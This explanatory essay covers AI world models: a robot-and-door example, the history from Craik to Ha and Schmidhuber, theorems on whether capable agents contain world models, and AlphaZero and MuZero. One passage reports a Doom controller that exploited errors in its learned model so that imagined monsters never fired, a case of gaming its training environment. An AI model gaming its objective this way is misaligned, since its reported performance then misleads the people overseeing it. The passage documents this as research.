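# Whether advanced AI systems will build their own models of the world

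## What a world model is and who can supply it

A world model is anything that lets a system predict how its environment will change, especially in response to the system's own actions. A chess program's rules for moving the pieces are a world model, and so are a weather service's equations for the atmosphere. In the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI), people wrote these models by hand, deciding what to describe and typing in the rules. An AI system can now also learn a model from data during training, or write one itself as a program. How far these AI-built models will replace human-written ones is an open question that matters to anyone who has to predict or oversee the systems that use them.

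Researchers disagree on how much the term "world model" covers. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, uses it for a component that learns how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions and can then generate whole episodes without using the real environment. An April 2026 overview in Mint applies it to Google's Project Genie, which turns a picture or a line of text into a scene that a user can explore. The overview also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks training a large language model already amounts to learning a world model. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) reports continuing disputes over what the model represents and how faithfully, whether it is innate or learned, and how to detect whether one exists. The broad definition, prediction of change, covers all of these uses.

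### A robot at a sticking door

An example from *Probabilistic Robotics*, a textbook by Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox, illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Class Meeting 03*, a set of University of Chicago course notes, gives a full version. A robot stands in front of a door that sticks. The *state* is the description of the situation at one moment, and here it has two possible values, open and closed. An *action* is something the robot can do, in this case push or do nothing. The *transition function*, which for this door fits in a small table, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken.

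| Door now | Action | Chance that the door is open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| closed | push | 0.8 |
| closed | do nothing | 0 |
| open | push | 1 |
| open | do nothing | 1 |

*Dream to Explore* (2021), a paper on autonomous systems that learn in simulation, writes the transition function as $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, where $z_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$.

The 0.8 is useful even when the robot only needs to estimate whether the door is open. In the Chicago exercise, the robot starts with no information about the door, so it gives each state a probability of 0.5. Its camera is unreliable, reporting "open" 60 percent of the time when the door is open and 20 percent of the time when it is closed. The robot waits, the camera reports "open", and the probability that the door is open rises to 0.75. Then the robot pushes. An open door stays open, and a closed door opens with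 probability 0.8, so the predicted probability is 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. If the camera reports "open" again, the weights are 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for open and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for closed, so the probability that the door is open rises to about 0.98.

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "push whenever the door looks closed". *Reward* is the number that the agent should make as large as possible over time. A *planner* is a procedure that uses a model to search over possible actions before the system acts. Suppose we extend the textbook case so that each push takes ten seconds and the robot could also reach the next room by a detour. Each push has a 0.8 chance of opening the door, so opening it takes 1.25 pushes on average, or 12.5 seconds. A planner with the table can calculate this before the robot touches the door, and choose to push if the detour would take longer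 than 12.5 seconds and to take the detour otherwise.

The table is also a *formal model*, meaning its author wrote it in a language with exact meaning (code, equations, logic), so that a computer can run it, a planner can search it and a person can prove things about it. For instance, one can prove from the table that a closed door will still be closed after three pushes with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. No proof can establish whether the table describes the real door accurately.

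### Four sources of the same knowledge

An engineer can supply the 0.8 by trying the door for an afternoon, or asking the caretaker, and writing the figure into the table. The result is a human-supplied model. Her larger contribution was deciding that the door has only two states, with no "ajar", and that damp weather does not matter.

A neural network can supply the world model instead. The robot's makers log thousands of pushes and train the network to predict what the camera will show after each one. Given a closed door and a push, the trained network assigns a probability of about 0.8 to "open". The makers did not enter that number by hand, and no single weight in the network stores it. The planner can query the network just as it queried the table, so this kind of component is usually called a separate learned model.

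Makers can also train a policy directly, without intending to build a model. A network receives the camera image and the length of the detour, picks an action, and earns more reward the sooner the robot gets through. No part of it is designed to predict whether a door will open. After enough practice, it pushes the door when the detour is longer than about 12.5 seconds and takes the detour when it is shorter. An observer who knows that a push takes ten seconds can divide 10 by 12.5 to infer a 0.8 chance that the door will open. The policy acts as a planner with the right probability would, and information about the environment held in a network trained for some other purpose is an implicit model.

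It is harder to say how much the policy contains, because it may hold only the cutoff. One test would be to fit a slower arm that takes twenty seconds per push and give the network that fact as an input. If the network stores the odds of the door opening in usable form, the switching point could move to 25 seconds without further practice. If training stored only the cutoff, the robot will keep switching at 12.5 seconds. For some classes of agent, there are proofs that sufficiently general competence requires an encoded model, but the task of opening a single door does not meet their conditions.

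The last possibility is an agent that writes its model down, as language-model agents have begun to do in experiments. Say it pushes the door 50 times, 25 times near the handle and 25 times near the hinge, and the door opens 40 times. The agent then writes this:

```
def push(door, place):
    if door == "open":
        return "open"
    p = 0.88 if place == "handle side" else 0.72
    return "open" if random() < p else "closed"
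```

The program also averages 0.8 over the agent's own pushes, but it includes a variable that the engineer's table lacks, the place where the hand lands. By adding this variable, the agent has changed the model's *ontology*, the kinds of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. The door may open more easily near the handle, as most doors do, but the evidence behind the two figures is 22 openings out of 25 against 18 out of 25, a gap that chance alone could well produce. The overall rate is uncertain too, since 40 successes in 50 tries are compatible with any true rate from roughly 0.67 to 0.89.

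All four robots might behave almost identically at this one door, but they differ in what it takes to update them when something changes. Suppose a caretaker oils the hinge and the door now opens 95 times in 100. The engineer edits one cell of her table, and anyone who can read code can edit one line of the program. The predictive network needs new recordings, and the reward-trained policy needs new practice. In the meantime, the policy has no component that anyone could inspect to find the odds its behavior is based on.

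### "Learned" and "formal" are separate properties

Whether a model was learned or written by people does not determine whether it is explicit or opaque. In the door example, the agent's program is learned, in the sense that its contents came from the agent's own experience, yet it is as formal as the engineer's table. The predictive network is also learned, but it has no rules to read. A model supplied by people can be inexact too. A note on the wall that reads "door sticks, give it a good shove" is a supplied model with no exact meaning.

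A neural network is also formal, in that its weights are exact numbers, its arithmetic is fully specified, and a computer runs it. Engineers can sometimes use this to prove modest things about small networks. But the specification describes multiplications and additions and contains no statements about doors, so a person who wants to know what the network implies about doors has to run it many times or examine its internals. A system can therefore have a good model of its own that nobody can read as rules.

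A formal statement isn't necessarily easy to understand either. A five-line program is easy to follow, but one with two million lines may be nearly as hard to follow as a neural network, even though every line has an exact meaning.

### From Craik's small-scale model to learned simulators

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea of a world model in 1943, a dozen years before anyone used the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by imitation and split prediction into three steps: translate an outside process into symbols, reason from those symbols to others, and translate the result back into an expectation about the world. He argued that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise.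 One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the same way as the tide does. Another was the model of the *Queen Mary* that shipbuilders tested in a tank because it was cheaper than testing a full-size ship at sea. Craik also warned that a working model is "bound somewhere to break down" because it differs from the thing it imitates.

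Early AI researchers took up the proposal by writing models by hand. The best-known is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. It conversed in English about toy blocks on a simulated table and moved them on request. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) described its "detailed world model" as a symbolic description consisting of a database of simple facts (this object is a block, it is red, it supports that one) and procedures for changing the scene and drawing conclusions about it. When told to pick up a big red block, SHRDLU first found somewhere to put the green block that was on top of it. When Winograd typed in a definition of a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then asked for one, the program planned and built it.

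All of this worked because Winograd had picked what he called a tiny bit of the world to talk about. He wrote that giving a program everything a person brings to a conversation was clearly folly at that stage. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU replied that it did not know, and when ordered to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. Winograd commented that the system could not look into the details of its own programs, although those programs defined what it could do. So even a model that a person had written line by line could hold knowledge that the program using it could not state.

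Hand-built models did not work well in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Quanta Magazine quotes his slogan that "the world is its own best model". His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without any central description of their surroundings. Many simple processes ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. A robot built this way would push the sticking door, look, and push again. It would not need the 0.8 to get through, but it would need something like it to judge whether a detour is quicker. Readers often thought Brooks had rejected models altogether. He later called that reading invalid, in a passage reprinted in a historical study with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*. He wrote that he rejected the traditional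 AI schemes of representation but allowed for "partial models of the world".

Around the same time Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, kept the model and dropped the human author. In his 1990 design one neural network, the model, learns to predict the system's next inputs, including special inputs for pain and pleasure. Another network, the controller, learns to act so as to reduce the predicted pain, and it does so by tracing errors back through the model to see which change in its actions would have helped. Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, was frank about how this could go wrong. If the controller settles into repeating one action, the model never gets the chance to learn what the alternatives would do. (A robot that always takes the detour will never find out that the door opens.)

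The same paper contains an early comparison between a learned model and a supplied one. Schmidhuber noted that one can sometimes skip training the model by writing down the equations of the environment, which requires "additional external knowledge". His students then tried the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart and got their best results with the hand-written equations. Before training, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts passed 1,000, though the pole never stayed up indefinitely.

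Twenty-eight years later, David Ha and Schmidhuber returned to the design with modern tools in *World Models* (2018). Their agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers, 32 of them for a car-racing game. A memory network uses the current list, the action and what went before to predict the probabilities of different next lists. A small controller, with 867 adjustable numbers compared with several million in the other two parts, picks the action. On the racing game, the agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard had 838. The same controller scored 632 without the memory network's contribution.

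The best-known experiment used the shooting game *Doom*. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it into the real game. It survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well over the 750 needed. In early runs, the controller had learned to exploit errors in the predictions by moving so that the imaginary monsters never fired or their fireballs fizzled out as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this with a "temperature" setting that makes the predictions more random. With the temperature very low, controllers scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the dream but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random (210). With a higher temperature, they scored 918 in the dream and 1,092 in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026)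 retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

The 1990 design already had most of the ideas here, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is probably right that the tools were what was new. They made it possible to learn a model from raw pixels. Quanta Magazine credits deep learning of this general kind with reviving Craik's idea.

### Building a model, relying on it, and what people still supply

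Discussions of AI-built models tend to conflate several questions, which the 2018 experiments help separate. One is whether a system can build a model of its environment. The systems in those experiments did so for a racing game and one room of *Doom*, using recordings of random play.

A system that learns a model may not rely on it in place of a supplied one, and the two games differ in this respect. In the racing game, the memory network was not given the score, so it could not have told a good drive from a bad one. The controller learned by driving in the actual game, and the learned model only gave it better inputs. In *Doom*, the learned model did take the game's place, and the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes "fully replacing" the real environment. Even so, scores in the real game showed which temperature to use. The gap between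 being able to learn a model and relying on it is plainer in the 1990 pole-balancing experiment, where a system that could learn a model was available but the hand-written equations still did better.

People still supply other things when an AI system builds its own model, and in the 2018 work they supplied a lot. Ha and Schmidhuber collected the data by running each game 10,000 times with a player that acted at random. They chose the set of actions (steer, accelerate, brake) and the goal, which in *Doom* was to stay alive as long as possible. They decided that the *Doom* model should predict death as a separate signal, and they gave it the same software interface as the real game. The model also copied a game that human programmers had written, so its rules came indirectly from people. An agent that writes its model as a program depends on people for other things, including a programming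 language that already has numbers, conditions and random draws.

The agent could supply some of what people now supply. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that random play would fail in harder environments, where an agent can observe large parts of the world only after it learns how to reach them. For these environments, they sketched a loop in which the agent acts, records what happens, improves its model, trains inside the improved model and then acts in the environment again. They also suggested rewarding the agent for visiting places where its predictions are poor. The agent would then gather its own data, but people would still choose the task and decide when the agent had completed it.

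## Theorems on whether a capable agent must contain a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately gave their agent a learned model. A designer could instead leave the model out, as Rodney Brooks did with his office robots, and hope that a good enough policy can do without one. Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent that can do enough things well must contain a model of its surroundings, even if no one built one in. The oldest proof falls well short of that claim, while recent ones come much closer but rely on assumptions that are hard to meet outside small test environments.

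### The good regulator theorem

The most famous attempt at such a theorem is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They wanted to move model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who designs a controller, and thought the result also applied to the brain.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system produces events, a regulator responds to each event, and the event and response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes, then shifting some probability toward the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all responses to a given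 event lead to the same outcome, and a designer can remove all but one of them without changing the outcomes. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each event, which Conant and Ashby count as a model of the system.

This is a very weak notion of a model. If a door opens at any push and a robot always pushes it, the outcome is always "open", so the entropy is zero. The robot's rule assigns "push" to both open and closed doors, which makes it a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, although the robot would behave the same way with no information about the door. A robot that always wedges the door shut also achieves zero entropy, because entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, not how good it is. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but called them "unnecessarily complex".

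In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) wrote that the original paper on the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He argues that its claim is false if "model" has its usual meaning of a reconstruction of how the system works.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, tried to keep the "good regulator" slogan by changing what counts as a model. They consider any agent that keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits. An observer can label each of the agent's internal states with the set of environment states that the agent "believes" possible, so that the labels update consistently as new observations arrive. The theorem covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps and needs few other assumptions, but the model depends on the observer's interpretation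 as well as on the agent, and it may be trivial. For example, a doorstop has only one internal state and does its job by staying in place, yet the theorem still lets an observer attribute beliefs to it. Virgo and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a designer has to begin by building a model.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can pursue many different goals in the same environment, unlike the doorstop, which does one thing. They also defined a model more strictly, as an estimate of the transition function with a limit on the error in each probability. Such an estimate can be wrong in a way that a doorstop's beliefs hardly can.

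The theorems assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state perfectly, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of actions. The sticking door example from the previous section needs a few changes to meet these conditions. The robot needs a third action, pulling the door shut, because otherwise it could never get from "open" back to "closed". Its camera must always show the door's state correctly, and the hinge must not be oiled, because that would change the probability that the door opens.

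A goal is a state to reach now, at the next step or eventually, and goals can be combined in sequence. For example, "get the door open, then shut, then open again" has three sub-goals, so Richens and colleagues assign it a *depth* of 3. A goal can also offer alternatives, any one of which is enough. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

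The theorem allows for imperfect agents through a *failure rate*, written δ. On every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed at least $(1-\delta)$ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 60 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time.

Given all this, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with

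$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, $P$ is 0.8. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 if the agent can handle goals of depth 11, 0.06 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001.

The formula implies that an agent that can pursue deep enough goals must encode accurate probabilities even if it is quite unreliable. For example, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must still encode the 0.8 to within about 0.06, provided it can maintain that ratio at depth 1,001.

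The theorem does not guarantee that an agent learns about rare events, which is a gap for anyone concerned about rare accidents. Suppose a push has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off an alarm. In 50 pushes the most likely number of alarms is zero, so the better side of any either-or bet about the count is the same as it would be if alarms never happened. An agent could therefore treat the alarm as impossible and still satisfy the theorem at depth 101. Richens and colleagues note that for any limited depth, there can be low-probability transitions that the agent need not learn.

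### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the model from the policy. An observer asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals about how often a transition will happen, then adjusts the goals until the agent's choice changes.

In the door example, the observer tells the robot it can succeed in either of two ways. It can start by pushing, and then the door must open *at most* $k$ times in five tries, or it can start by waiting, and then the door must open *more than* $k$ times. The first move doesn't count as a try and only signals which alternative the robot has chosen. Each try consists of two sub-goals (get back to the closed door and push it, then see the required result), so five tries and the first move make a goal of depth 11. If the true probability that a push opens the door is 0.8, the odds of success are as follows.

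| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | wait |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | wait |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | wait |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 | wait |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | push |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | push |

The choice flips at $k = 4$, which gives an estimate of 4/5, or 0.8. The estimate matches the true probability exactly only by luck, since five tries can only produce estimates in fifths. An observer who saw the flip at 4, and knew only that the robot's failure rate was at most 0.1, could work out that the true probability is between about 0.67 and 0.88, a range that narrows with more tries.

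A robot with a badly wrong estimate might open with a push at $k = 3$. It would then succeed at most 26 percent of the time when 74 percent was possible, which is far outside its 10 percent allowance. A robot that is competent at these goals can therefore be only slightly wrong about the door. The observer needs only the robot's opening move for each value of $k$, so the robot doesn't have to carry out any of the tries. The observer can fill in the whole transition table by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state.

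The same procedure works on any agent that meets the assumptions, whatever its architecture or training. It uses only the agent's choices, while a probe needs access to the network's internal activity.

### Why agents with only immediate goals are exempt

The bound is uninformative for an agent that can only handle goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that such agents can do without a world model, so this is not just a weakness of the proof. The theorem concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals must all come true immediately after the next action. Even if the agent is optimal on every such goal, its policy puts no limit on what the transition probabilities might be.

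The door example shows why. If the goal is "open at the next moment" and the door is closed, the robot should push whether the chance of success is 0.8 or 0.3. It needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to work. For the proof, Richens and colleagues construct an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

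Brooks's model-free approach may be enough for a machine that only has to react well from moment to moment. But according to Richens and colleagues, there is "no model-free path" to an agent that generalizes across long sequences of sub-goals.

### Testing the procedure on trained agents

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on small trained agents. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible results for each action in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell as follows.

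| Depth setting of the questions | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Asking deeper questions helps little beyond a depth of about 50, while more training keeps helping. One would expect this if most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned rather than from the questioning.

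The experiment deliberately violated the theorem's main assumption. Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered good estimates, and the average error shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet the assumption. In practice, a low *average* failure rate seems to be what matters.

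However, these agents were model-based. Each one learned a transition table from its experience and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that table, so recovering it from the agent's choices alone was a fair test of the procedure. The experiment did not test whether an agent built without a model ends up with one, and the support for that claim comes from the theorem.

### Random choices and hidden states

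Two of the theorem's assumptions look especially unrealistic, because many trained policies choose partly at random and few agents outside board games see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though doing so involves a tradeoff.

Randomness could in principle let an agent dodge the procedure. On any of the either-or goals about the door, the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so a robot that picks its opening move by tossing a coin can succeed half the time and never does worse than half as well as possible. It encodes nothing about the door. For this reason, Cifuentes has to require a failure rate below one half, where the original theorem allowed anything below 1. The guaranteed accuracy is also worse. With $m$ tries, the limit on the error becomes

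$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac{1}{m}, \qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the door with δ = 0.1, the two guarantees compare like this.

| Goal depth | Tries | Richens and colleagues, no randomness | Cifuentes, randomness allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

At depth 11, the new guarantee is no better than a blind guess of 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5. By depth 1,001, randomness weakens the guarantee only slightly.

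Cifuentes proves that, surprisingly, the same guarantee holds even if the agent sees only partial observations. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent, yet it must still encode how the world works. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, even though the agent can't see them. To satisfy the goals in the proof, the agent needs skill only in its opening move, when it must choose the better bet. After that it can move at random, because it will eventually reach the right state often enough by chance. It may even achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. For example, when everything looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need the transition probabilities.

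Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, addresses that harder version, in which success depends on what the agent observes. Different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations, so an agent can perform well without encoding the right one. Nayebi proves the weaker result that if an agent predicts the results of action sequences well on average, its memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. For example, a robot that can't see a door's hinge needn't represent rust, but if doors that stuck yesterday usually stick today, its memory must reflect in some form which doors stuck yesterday.

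Nayebi also replaces the worst-case assumption with an average one, which fits what Richens and colleagues saw in their experiment. The argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. At $k = 3$ in the door example, the better bet wins 74 percent of the time and the worse one 26 percent, so a robot's failure rate rises quickly as it makes the worse bet more often. If its failure rate on that bet is 0.1, it can choose wrongly at most about 16 percent of the time. When the two options are almost equally likely to win, its failure rate stays low whichever it chooses, so its choices reveal little. If the average failure rate over all these bets is low, the average error in the recovered table is low too, even if the agent does very badly on a few of them.

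Cifuentes also simplifies the goals used in the original theorem. Those goals are unwieldy because one like "at most two openings in five tries" covers every order in which the openings could come. Cifuentes shows that much simpler bets suffice, such as a run of openings against a run of failures. An optimal robot would rather bet on seven openings in a row (a chance of about 0.21) than on a single failure (0.2), but it would choose the single failure over eight openings in a row (0.17). From those two choices alone, an observer can tell that the probability of an opening is between about 0.797 and 0.812. This version requires an agent that doesn't randomize, and its error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

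### New environments take more knowledge than new goals

All of these results hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) varied the environment instead in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that an agent that performs well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a *causal* model of it, meaning a model of what causes what.

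That is more than a transition function contains. Suppose a lamp above the door is lit whenever the door is open. The robot's state now includes whether the door is open and whether the lamp is lit. A transition table gives the odds of each combination after each action, and a planner can use it to reach any goal the robot receives. But the same table fits a mechanism in which the opening door switches on the lamp and one in which the lamp's circuit releases the door. The difference doesn't matter unless someone changes the wiring. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know which mechanism is in place in order to adapt. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

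Nayebi points out another limit on what one can recover. The transition table covers interventions, such as the chance that the door will open if the robot pushes, but it doesn't in general cover counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion if the robot had acted differently. Suppose pushing at the handle and pushing at the hinge each work 80 percent of the time. They might succeed and fail on the same occasions, or independently of each other. The table is identical either way, so after a push at the handle fails, one can't tell from the table whether a push at the hinge would have worked. An agent could perform perfectly on all the goals in the proof without encoding the answer.

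These limits matter for anyone who wants to use a recovered model to find out why something went wrong, because the theorem for changing goals doesn't guarantee that the model contains the answer.

### What the theorems leave open

The word "contain" in the title of the 2025 paper means that the agent has at least an implicit model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes enough information to reconstruct the transition function, but they state that this doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan. A programmer could in principle write out a list with the right opening move for every possible goal. The list would meet the definition of a capable agent, and the procedure would recover 0.8 from it, but nothing in it searches over actions or predicts anything.

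The result also doesn't show that the agent's model is formal. The procedure produces a formal table, but the observer chooses the table's states beforehand, such as "open" and "closed" for a door, and only the numbers come from the agent. The procedure therefore can't reveal the agent's own ontology. If a robot had come to sort doors by some feature that its makers never thought of, questions about "open" and "closed" would not reveal that feature.

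The procedure also needs an extra assumption to recover the agent's beliefs. The main theorem concerns the true probabilities, which a competent agent must roughly match. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent instead acts consistently with its own model, the same procedure returns that model, even if it is wrong. An agent with good knowledge but a bad planner might meet neither condition, so the procedure could miss much of what the agent knows.

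The theorems don't establish whether an agent must learn its model or can be given one. Richens and colleagues write that a capable agent "must have learned" a model, but their proof concerns only the agent's behavior. An engineer could enter the correct transition table, add a planner, and produce an agent that satisfies every condition. The result rules out general competence over long sequences of goals without accurate information about the environment. It gives no reason to think that information supplied by people would work less well than information the agent gathered itself, except where people lack that information.

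It is harder to tell whether any real system meets the conditions. Some existing agents accept goals in the formal language that the proof uses, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on them. But the procedure would be hard to scale. The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gave 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities to recover. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and about a billion billion transitions for each action. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable procedures to future work. The proof also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes environments where something irreversible can happen, such as a vase breaking or a hard disk being wiped.

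The weakest point may be the goals. "Begin by waiting, and then have the door open more than three times in five" is more like a quiz question about probability than a task. Cifuentes comes close to this objection when he observes that, in the version with hidden states, the agent only has to work out correctly which bet is likelier to win. If competence means answering such questions well, it's not very surprising that a competent agent has the answers. Richens and colleagues would reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that an agent which can pursue any long goal should be able to pursue these. That reply is fair for a truly general agent, but less convincing for a system that does well on a wide range of useful work and has never had to judge how often a door will stick. Nayebi makes the more general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must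 distinguish between situations that its goals never test.

If the theorem does apply, it limits what AI systems can achieve as well as requiring them to contain a world model. Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent to generalize across long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment. If neither people nor machines can learn such a model in advance, nobody can guarantee that the agent will cope with long tasks. It will have to learn some of what it needs during the task, no faster than the environment responds.

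## Trials of learned models against human-supplied ones in games and weather forecasting

The theorems don't settle whether a learned model can do the job of a human-supplied one, so the question has to be tested. Games and weather forecasting are good tests because people already have strong models of both. Researchers have tried learned models in both fields and compared their results with those of human-supplied models.

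### How AlphaZero searches with the rules of the game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It had no human games to study, no library of openings and no human estimates of what each piece is worth, but its developers gave it the rules, which are a perfect model of its environment.

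AlphaZero picks its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a growing tree of possible continuations. A neural network guides the search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which helps the search focus on promising moves. It also outputs a *value*, which estimates the final result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, and each simulation went as follows.

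1. Starting from the current position, the program picks a move, favoring moves with a high average value so far, a high probability from the network and few visits.
2. The rules of the game give the resulting position exactly. The program keeps picking moves in this way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
3. The network evaluates the new position. If the game is over there, the rules supply the result instead.
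4. The program adds this value to the running average of every move that led to the position.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wrote out the formula for step 1 as it appears in a later DeepMind program with much the same search. Slightly simplified, the program picks the move with the highest

$$Q + 1.25\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

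Here $Q$ is the move's average value, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $P$ is the probability the network assigns to it. $N$ is the number of visits to this move, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. After 100 visits, a choice between three moves might look like this.

| Move | Average value $Q$ | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
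| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 16 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.55 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average, because A has already had most of the visits. If B keeps giving poor results, its score drops and the search goes back to A. In match play, AlphaZero makes the move with the most visits when the search ends. In training, it also adjusts the network so that its move probabilities shift toward the visit counts and its value estimates toward the actual game results.

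AlphaZero trained for nine hours by playing 44 million games of chess against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It played similar matches in shogi and Go.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero and Stockfish both searched with the same human-supplied model, the rules of chess. Their match therefore compared AlphaZero's learned evaluation of positions with Stockfish's largely handcrafted one. Stockfish searched far faster, at 70 million positions per second against AlphaZero's 80,000.

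### How MuZero searches without them

Schrittwieser and colleagues then replaced the supplied model with a learned one in their program, MuZero. They identified three ways AlphaZero's search uses the rules: to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognize that a game has ended. In MuZero, the learned model does all three.

- The representation function, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, turns what the program has observed so far into a block of numbers called a hidden state.
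- The dynamics function, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$, reads move probabilities and a value from a hidden state.

To choose a chess move, MuZero encodes the board once with $h$. It then applies $g$ wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules, so the search runs through hidden states instead of board positions. The search can continue past checkmate and consider illegal moves deep in the tree, but in practice the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games.

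For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the beginning and applies $g$ to the next five actions in the record. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the total error

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(\text{reward error}+\text{value error}+\text{policy error}\right)$$

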